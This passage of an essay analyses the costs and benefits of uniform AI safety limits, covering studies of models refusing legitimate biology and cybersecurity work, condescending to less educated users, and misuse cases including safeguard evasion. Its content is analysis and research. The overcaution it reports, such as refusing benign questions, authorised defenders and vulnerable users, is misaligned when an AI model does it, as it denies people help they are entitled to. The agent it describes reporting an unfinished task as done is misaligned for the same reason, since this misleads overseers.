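Vals AI, a firm that tests AI models, found a similar pattern when it independently tested Fable 5 at launch. It reported that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The firm scored the model once with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Fable's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The lower scores reflect the experience of researchers who used the programming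 interface without setting up a fallback, because they got no answer when Fable refused.

Security workers gained more from Fable 5.1 than biologists did. Anthropic now lets the public model look for flaws in software, but not write code that exploits them. The company expected its cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often in an average session of Claude Code, its programming tool. Fable 5.1 still passes some legitimate work to Opus, including penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Because the new model was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin, and the safeguards remained more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

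Requests for research and development in the life sciences still went to Opus under Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 has since replaced Fable 5.1 as the public model, and the rates for earlier versions may not hold for it. Professionals who want the advanced biology capabilities must apply for Mythos 5.2, so their loss now depends partly on whether they can pass the checks.

### How much a weaker answer costs

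How much a user loses in a fallback depends on how far Opus is behind Fable on the task, and this can change even when the rule doesn't. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%, with a standard error of about four points for each. On this measure, a scientist whom the safeguards moved from Fable 5 to Opus 5 lost nothing. Fable 5.1 then scored 52.6%, so the same scientist was now losing a lot of capability, although Anthropic's rule on research biology had stayed much the same.

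These scores are only a rough guide, because Anthropic tested the Fable models with their safeguards on, so Opus completed some of their tasks. The scores also don't isolate the subjects that the safeguards restrict. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 give a better idea of what a drug designer might be missing. Anthropic asked the model to design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, an early step in developing many medicines, and had outside laboratories test the designs. Nearly 50% worked, compared with 10% to 15% in typical protein design. A designer using Opus 5 may do better than the typical rate, so she may lose less than this comparison suggests.

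Safeguards can also lower a model's performance on work unrelated to weapons. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, the public version scored 55.8% and the restricted version 60.9%. The difference comes from screening, since both versions had the same training.

Safety training could spread the loss more evenly, by making a model slightly worse at everything. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found little sign of this in exams, where the model averaged 73.7% before training on human feedback and 74.0% afterwards, though the training made it worse at judging how likely its answers were to be right. That training also taught the model to be helpful, which may have offset a small loss from the safety training. O'Brien and colleagues likewise saw no loss on unrelated subjects when they filtered dangerous biology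 out of the training text. Neither result comes from a current frontier model, but both suggest that the main losses fall on people who work on or near a restricted subject.

### Public health, biology and security

The most serious report of such a loss concerns the 2026 hantavirus outbreak. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Digital Trends, Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen. A safeguard that slows the response to an outbreak may harm the non-users it is supposed to protect.

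Fable 5 was probably not responsible, because it was available for only three days between 11 April and 24 June. The first death was on 11 April, according to Warnock (2026), in *Warnock Letter to Sec. Kennedy about CDC comms re hantavirus*, and the CDC was about to end its response by 24 June, when the Journal ran a report that AJMC cites. In May, people using earlier Claude models were already complaining in an online discussion, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*. One user could ask about the virus, but Claude flagged the chat when the user asked about developing a vaccine. Another asked for a forecast of hantavirus in the United States and got a notice about Claude Sonnet 4.6's safety filters. Anonymous posts can't show how common these blocks were, but they make the report about the CDC easier to believe.

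Biologists ran into much broader blocks when Fable launched. Journalists at The Verge and Business Insider found that Fable sent the question "What are mitochondria" and questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms to Opus 4.8, according to Silicon Canals. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the classifier triggered in Claude Code even when the only message was "Hello".

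The classifiers also check files and stored memory, which may explain the blocked greeting. If a disease modeller's project folder is full of epidemiology, her work files may trigger the safeguards whatever she types. A software engineer could send the same greeting and get a reply from Fable. The August update should have helped with basic questions about cells, but an epidemiologist's files are more likely to resemble the research that Anthropic still restricts.

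Security companies complained about the complete withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, one executive warned that a blunt restriction could slow software repairs and push people towards less transparent workarounds. Cutting off only foreign nationals would instead have divided companies' engineering teams.

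### When defenders sound like attackers

The best measurements of wrongful refusals in security come from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams of students protect working computer systems from professional attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests that the students made to AI models while defending their systems. Every request served a legitimate purpose, so any refusal was a mistake.

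The three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open model Llama 3.3, refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. These figures count vague answers that avoided useful detail as well as outright refusals. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer before anyone attacks it, and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. They refused no requests to analyse logs, which record what a system has been doing.

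Models also refused more often when requests contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload" (30.5%, compared with 11.2% for the rest). Some of this difference may come from the tasks, because a student who writes "payload" probably wants different help than one who asks about logs. Campbell and colleagues also found that a list of such terms predicted refusals poorly, while a measure of the whole request's meaning predicted them well. The models seem to have learned to avoid anything that resembles an attack, which often includes defensive work.

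The models refused students more often when they explained that they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the contest or the student's defensive role, and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed these statements from the same requests, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the explanations themselves seem to have caused some of the refusals. Attackers do lie about being authorised, so there is some reason to doubt such claims. But the effect penalised honest people for explaining their purpose, and an experienced user could avoid it by saying less.

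All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. It is still difficult to judge a request by its topic or by the user's stated purpose. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose that developers look at the technical content instead. Developers would consider how much an answer would help an attack, how much harm that could do, how useful the answer would be to defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. A common hardening request could then get an answer even if it contained alarming words.

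People can often reword a refused request or do the task by hand. An automated agent may be unable to do either, and might leave a system exposed while reporting that the task is finished. Organisations that have to use approved models also have fewer ways around a refusal. An attacker can choose an open model and remove its safeguards, but a hospital's security team probably can't get permission to do the same.

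### The same biology question, nineteen models

A biologist's loss also depends on which company's model she uses. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) sent 141 protein-design requests to 19 models, five times each. The requests came in sets of three that asked for the same work on different proteins. One set asked for a molecule that binds tightly to a human protein (classed as benign), then to a protein from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis (borderline), and then to a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates (dual-use).

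The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Caution about toxins alone can't explain the top rate, because a third of the test requests were benign. Even if the strictest model refused every borderline and dual-use request, it must also have refused about 84% of the benign ones to reach 94.6% overall.

Weidener and colleagues found that the company behind a model predicted how often it refused, but whether the model came from the United States or Asia did not. Models they reached through Anthropic's own interface had about 21 times the odds of refusing. Nearly all of these refusals cited safety policy in much the same way, and the researchers suspect that the refusals came from the service around the models rather than from each model's own reasoning about the request.

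Refusing more often didn't make a model better at telling risky requests from harmless ones. The team measured this with Youden's J, which here is the share of dual-use requests a model refuses minus the share of benign ones. A model that refuses every request, or none, scores 0. Grok 4.20, from xAI, had the best score, 0.787, though six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than previous versions without getting any better at catching dual-use requests. In that case at least, the added refusals denied access to users with harmless requests without protecting anyone.

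If a protein designer relies on one of the strictest models, it may refuse most of her work, even when the protein is harmless. She can switch to a more permissive model if her employer allows it and the model is good enough. If she has automated a long series of steps, one refusal can stop the whole process.

Developers could instead sort biology questions by who should get an answer, as Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues propose in *BioTIER* (2026). They had 15 specialists with doctorates write 542 prompts, including 144 that a model should always answer because they are plainly harmless or are about general or well-known facts on a risky subject. The narrowest group of risky prompts covers help that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as getting hold of dangerous live pathogens. Marshall and colleagues would deny general users this help. A second group covers techniques with legitimate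 scientific uses, such as general methods for engineering viruses, which they would give to verified researchers. Under a uniform limit, those researchers lose help with both groups.

### Who the user appears to be

A model may also treat people differently when they ask the same question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) compares how GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 answered 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with and without a short biography of the user before each question. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

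Claude refused almost 11% of the questions when the user seemed to be a less educated foreigner with limited English, compared with 3.61% when it was given no user biography. The other two models refused such users slightly less often than they refused users without a biography. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the question seemed outside the user's experience in a small village and that it did not want to mislead them. It had answered such questions correctly for other users. Of Claude's responses to less educated users that the researchers checked, 43.74% contained condescending or mocking language.

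Weaker answers are harder to notice than refusals. On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. Nationality had a less consistent effect. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians and better for Chinese users than it did with no biography, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no difference by country.

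The models tested are now old, and few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. But they point out that a chatbot with a memory can gradually collect the same facts about a user. A rule against misleading people could then lead a model to withhold more from users it judges unlikely to understand, even though nobody wrote the rule with those users in mind.

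People with limited English may also find it harder to recover from a wrongful refusal. Anthropic advises users to edit a flagged message, which helps most if they can express the same idea in several ways. Fluent users may get past many false positives by rewording, while others may accept a weaker answer or give up. Developers who count only the first refusal would miss this difference.

### Describing faces to blind users

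The people who lost the most from a 2023 limit on AI descriptions of faces were already at a disadvantage. Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, was testing a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could describe photographs. Jonathan Mosen, a blind man in New Zealand, told The New York Times that the app had stopped describing people's faces to him, with a message that it had obscured them for privacy reasons.

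The model could recognise some public figures, and OpenAI worried about laws in places such as Illinois that restrict the use of people's facial data without their consent. Its other main worry was that the model might make offensive or mistaken judgements about someone's sex or mood. The limit therefore protected outsiders, namely the people in the photographs.

Sighted users lost little from the restriction because they could look at the picture. Mosen needed the description to learn what everyone else in the room could see. The rule therefore increased inequality between blind and sighted people, even though it applied to both. A telic egalitarian who might defend other uniform limits would have a reason to oppose this one, and so would someone who gives priority to the worse off.

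The privacy worry also applied much more to naming people than to describing them. In September 2023, OpenAI said it was working on ways for Be My Eyes to describe people's features without naming them, and that it hoped eventually to let blind users identify people as sighted users do. With descriptions alone, a blind person could learn that a smiling woman with grey hair had entered the room, but would still have to ask who she was.

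## Whether the limits protect anyone

When a uniform limit denies a virologist most of the help she wanted from a model, she has less to complain about if the limit also stops someone from getting a weapon. Such a limit resembles policy C in the four-policy example. She has much more to complain about if that person can get the same help by switching models. The limit then resembles policy D, and the levelling-down objection applies in full.

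### The harm a model adds

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could do without it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that estimates of this risk depend on the baseline. A company can compare its model with unaided people, the models available in an earlier year, its own previous model or a competitor's.

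The right baseline for judging a limit is what attackers could still use while it is in place. The method that led to the export order of June 2026 looked alarming compared with a world without AI, but less alarming after Anthropic showed that weaker models could find the same flaws.

In the example, misuse costs each outsider 24 points when everyone has the full model. If r is the share of that harm that would happen anyway by other means, a uniform limit raises each outsider's welfare to:

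36 + 24 × (1 − r)

In Policy C, r is 0 and outsiders reach 60, while in Policy D, r is 1 and outsiders stay at 36. Most real limits probably fall between the two policies.

One specialist and one ordinary user together lose 55 points. With n outsiders for each such pair, the limit raises total welfare compared with full capability for all if:

24 × (1 − r) × n > 55

Three outsiders are enough if r, the share of the harm that attackers could do without the model, is 0, but it takes 23 if r is 0.9 and about 230 if r is 0.99. Since outsiders vastly outnumber specialists, someone who adds up welfare might support a limit even at an r of 0.99. A contractualist who judges by prospects would object at a much lower r, because at 0.9 each outsider already gains only 2.4 points while each specialist loses 40.

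### Trials with novices and experts

Language models greatly help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with expert scores. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

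Laboratory work is harder to improve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of novices doing dual-use biology by hand. Its 153 participants did tasks that modelled part of the work of engineering a virus. Those with language models did an estimated 1.42 times as well as those without, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made their performance somewhat worse or more than doubled it.

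Both trials may understate what models can do now. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. In Zhang's trial, the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best available help. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could take the first steps in using specialist biology software, which could reduce the expertise a person needs.

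Experts may be more dangerous than novices because they need less help. In an Anthropic trial of 33 biologists with doctorates, those using a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on virology and catastrophe-planning tasks, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Anthropic treats several of its models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known biological or chemical weapons. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon, but it relied heavily on small groups of experts for this judgement, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

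*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. But Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the research organisation RAND, said in August that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed.

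These trials compare AI with the internet, not with other AI, so none of them measures what a limit on one model achieves. Suppose novices get 10% of answers right with the internet alone and 41.6% with the best model before it is restricted. If a model that anyone can download would get them to 38%, the restriction removes only 3.6 of the 31.6 points that AI adds, or about a ninth. The trials show that AI as a whole makes a difference, which a developer needs to establish before restricting anything, but the share that a restriction removes depends on which other models are available.

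### Models that anyone can download

Guerra's team at RAND tested several of these open-weight models. In an interview with RAND, she said that they were quite comparable in capability to frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors. She thought it unclear whether anyone would ever build safeguards that resist tampering. O'Brien and colleagues have tried to do so by filtering dangerous text out of the training data.

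Many open-weight models have weak safeguards to begin with. On the BioTIER test, the best open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, scored only 47.1% for refusing what Marshall and colleagues think a model should refuse. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest score of any model, at 5.6%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* warns that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if highly capable and permissive open models exist.

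The capability of open models is therefore crucial, but developers often publish too little to determine it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for testing such models. Of 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four and most met none. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open model Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall. Moonshot also says the model beat Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch, but skill at programming is only loose evidence of skill at virology.

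OpenAI ran a more direct test on GPT-oss. It trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them, then compared them with existing models. On biology risk tests, they were about level with the best open models or slightly ahead. Across all of OpenAI's tests, they were behind its closed model, o3. This suggests that releasing GPT-oss added little risk at the time, although a small increase is less reassuring when the baseline keeps rising.

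Safeguards on hosted models, which run on the developer's own computers, can also be overcome, but they can still protect people if they make misuse slower, more expensive or easier to detect. Someone who has the information for a biological attack must still obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. RAND (2026) recommends nine measures that would work together, including screening orders for biological materials, monitoring AI use and responding rapidly to outbreaks.

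According to the same strategy, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with few resources. A state or a well-funded group can work around such barriers, and the fear of being caught is more likely to deter it. A limit on a hosted model therefore protects outsiders mainly from people who lack the skill or patience to set up an alternative. They are only some of the people who might want a weapon, but they may be the ones AI helps most.

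### Whom safeguards have stopped

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research at a military institute would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it.

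The classifier stopped Claude from helping the researchers with the original request, but the platform's developer had already arranged for another company's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The research continued, and Claude helped edit the written results.

In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Safeguards on the stronger models confined this work to two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that these two gave mostly clerical help, much less than a better model would have. This is good evidence that a limit can reduce how much help someone gets from a company's models.

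The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, so the case is not evidence that the limit prevented an attack. Research on how bird flu adapts could help others recognise a dangerous natural strain early. If the scientists were honest, the safeguards may have held back useful work, though they could still have protected outsiders from a laboratory accident. Measuring how much harm the limit avoided would require knowing what the researchers would have done with the stronger model and what they achieved with other tools instead.

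Much of the other biology work went ahead. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. Two projects on venoms and toxins also continued with little interruption, because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot both allow beneficial work and prevent harm when nobody can tell what the user intends, and that the only safe way to offer frontier biology is through programmes for trusted users. In 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

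Intent was clearer in a case outside biology. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and it test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude. The ban probably slowed the group down, though nobody can say by how much.

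Anthropic also stopped hackers, often after they had done damage. Suspected members of one criminal collective had already entered an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. None of the hacking cases involved Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. This may mean those safeguards work, but the hackers were achieving a great deal with weaker models, and Fable was available only late in the period.

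David Stiefel, a biosecurity expert at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), advises against either dismissing the findings or overreacting to them. He also writes that there is now clear evidence that some actors will try to misuse AI, in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. He is right about the hackers, but he claims more about the biologists than Anthropic did.

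The chikungunya investigation began with a blocked request, so the classifier helped the developer detect suspicious use as well as block it. If strict limits drive suspicious people to a model running on their own computers, the developer can no longer detect them, and outsiders could end up less safe than under a looser limit with good monitoring.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Some companies have reserved the right to relax a limit when a rival's model makes it pointless. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because the added risk "would be small". If it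 did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

OpenAI set more conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the rival's position, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. The last condition is odd if the rival's model has made OpenAI's limit useless, since keeping any of the limit would then be levelling down. OpenAI's stated reason is to avoid a race to the bottom, so the protection would have to come from the effect of stricter safeguards on other companies.

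Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for relaxing a limit without changing the risk of misuse. Attackers must know about a rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing extra from having both models. They think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely. An attacker may know only the most famous chatbot, for example, or may find an open model hard to run. The company must also know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, which companies struggle to measure even for their own models.

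The same conditions can test whether an existing limit protects anyone. A limit on a well-known model still helps outsiders if an attacker doesn't know about an unrestricted model or cannot run it.

The reasoning also fails for harm that users suffer themselves. If two chatbots give bad advice to people in distress, more people are exposed than if only one does. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety requirements because a competitor had killed more passengers. This comparison fits a suicidal ChatGPT user better than a potential victim of bioterrorism, because a careful airline protects its own passengers even if other airlines are careless, but a terrorist can choose the most careless AI company.

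Even if each company judges its own effect on risk accurately, the combined risk can be large. If ten companies in turn each accept a 5% increase in risk as small, the total risk rises by about 63%. Two companies with equally dangerous models can each argue that its own limit is useless because the other has none. Each would be right, yet outsiders would be safe if both kept their limits. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable.

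A company that keeps its limit while others have none may therefore be levelling down when judged alone, even though it contributes to a policy that would protect people if others joined. That potential protection is a stronger reason to seek an agreement than to make users bear the loss indefinitely if no agreement is likely. RAND similarly found that several of its recommended measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

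### How protection becomes levelling down

A limit that begins as protection can turn into levelling down even if the rule never changes. When only one company has a capability, withholding it may keep it from almost every attacker. As other models catch up, r in the earlier formula rises towards 1, and policy C gradually becomes policy D.

Training on another model's answers speeds this up. Anthropic says Alibaba was behind more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used Claude's answers to train its Qwen models, some of which are open-weight. Anthropic has a commercial interest in opposing this practice, but it also gives a safety reason. In its own research, a model trained on a frontier model's answers could gain dangerous biological abilities even when those answers contained little biology, and the frontier model's safeguards did not carry over.

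Users can also lose less from a limit as the capability spreads, since honest people can switch to other models too. According to CBS News, when OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked Hugging Face's attempts to investigate because they misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Organisations that have to use approved models cannot switch so easily, so an outdated limit does the most harm to people who follow rules. This makes it less fair than its effect on the average user suggests.

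The justification for a limit needs periodic review. Each capability should be considered separately, because the newest model may still offer some help that is unavailable elsewhere. A developer could then release what open models already provide and keep restricting the rest. Several measurements would help show when a limit has stopped protecting people.

| What to measure | Result if the limit still protects | Result if it has become levelling down |
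|---|---|---|
| How well people do hard, relevant tasks with the full restricted model, compared with the best open model without its safeguards | They do clearly better with the restricted model | They do equally well with either |
| What blocked users do next | Many give up or get much weaker help | Nearly all finish the same work by other means |
| How other capable models respond to dangerous requests | They refuse, and few people can get around the refusal | At least one that is easy to find and use gives full help |

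The tasks have to be hard enough to show differences between the models, because equal scores on an easy test could make a valuable limit look pointless. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tests are no longer informative, and that recent progress is concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. The trials should also include both novices and experts, because an open model might replace the restricted one for experts long before it does for novices.

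Refusal tests need to be repeated often. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models only weeks later, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score had risen by 28 percentage points, GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15, Grok 4.20's had fallen by 12, and Claude Opus 4.8's had held steady. Weidener and colleagues included 15 requests that every model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse even these. Counting refusals alone can mislead, because half of the 18 models they checked for partial answers sometimes expressed caution about a dual-use request and then helped anyway.

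Following blocked users is harder, since a developer can't see what they do after they leave. Companies could learn more by sharing warning signs with one another, as RAND recommends, though this would give them more information about honest users too. Someone other than the developer should also examine the results, because a company may be too quick to drop a limit that drives customers away or too slow to drop one that hampers its rivals.

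Even good measurements will leave doubt about rare catastrophes, and the worse a mistake would be, the more evidence a developer should demand before lifting a limit. It could reasonably keep a limit on help with a pandemic pathogen until there is strong evidence that equally useful help is available elsewhere. Weaker evidence should be enough to lift a limit on help with finding ordinary software flaws, because weeks of delay may leave defenders exposed. A developer that hosts its model can also lift a limit for a trial period and restore it if misuse rises.
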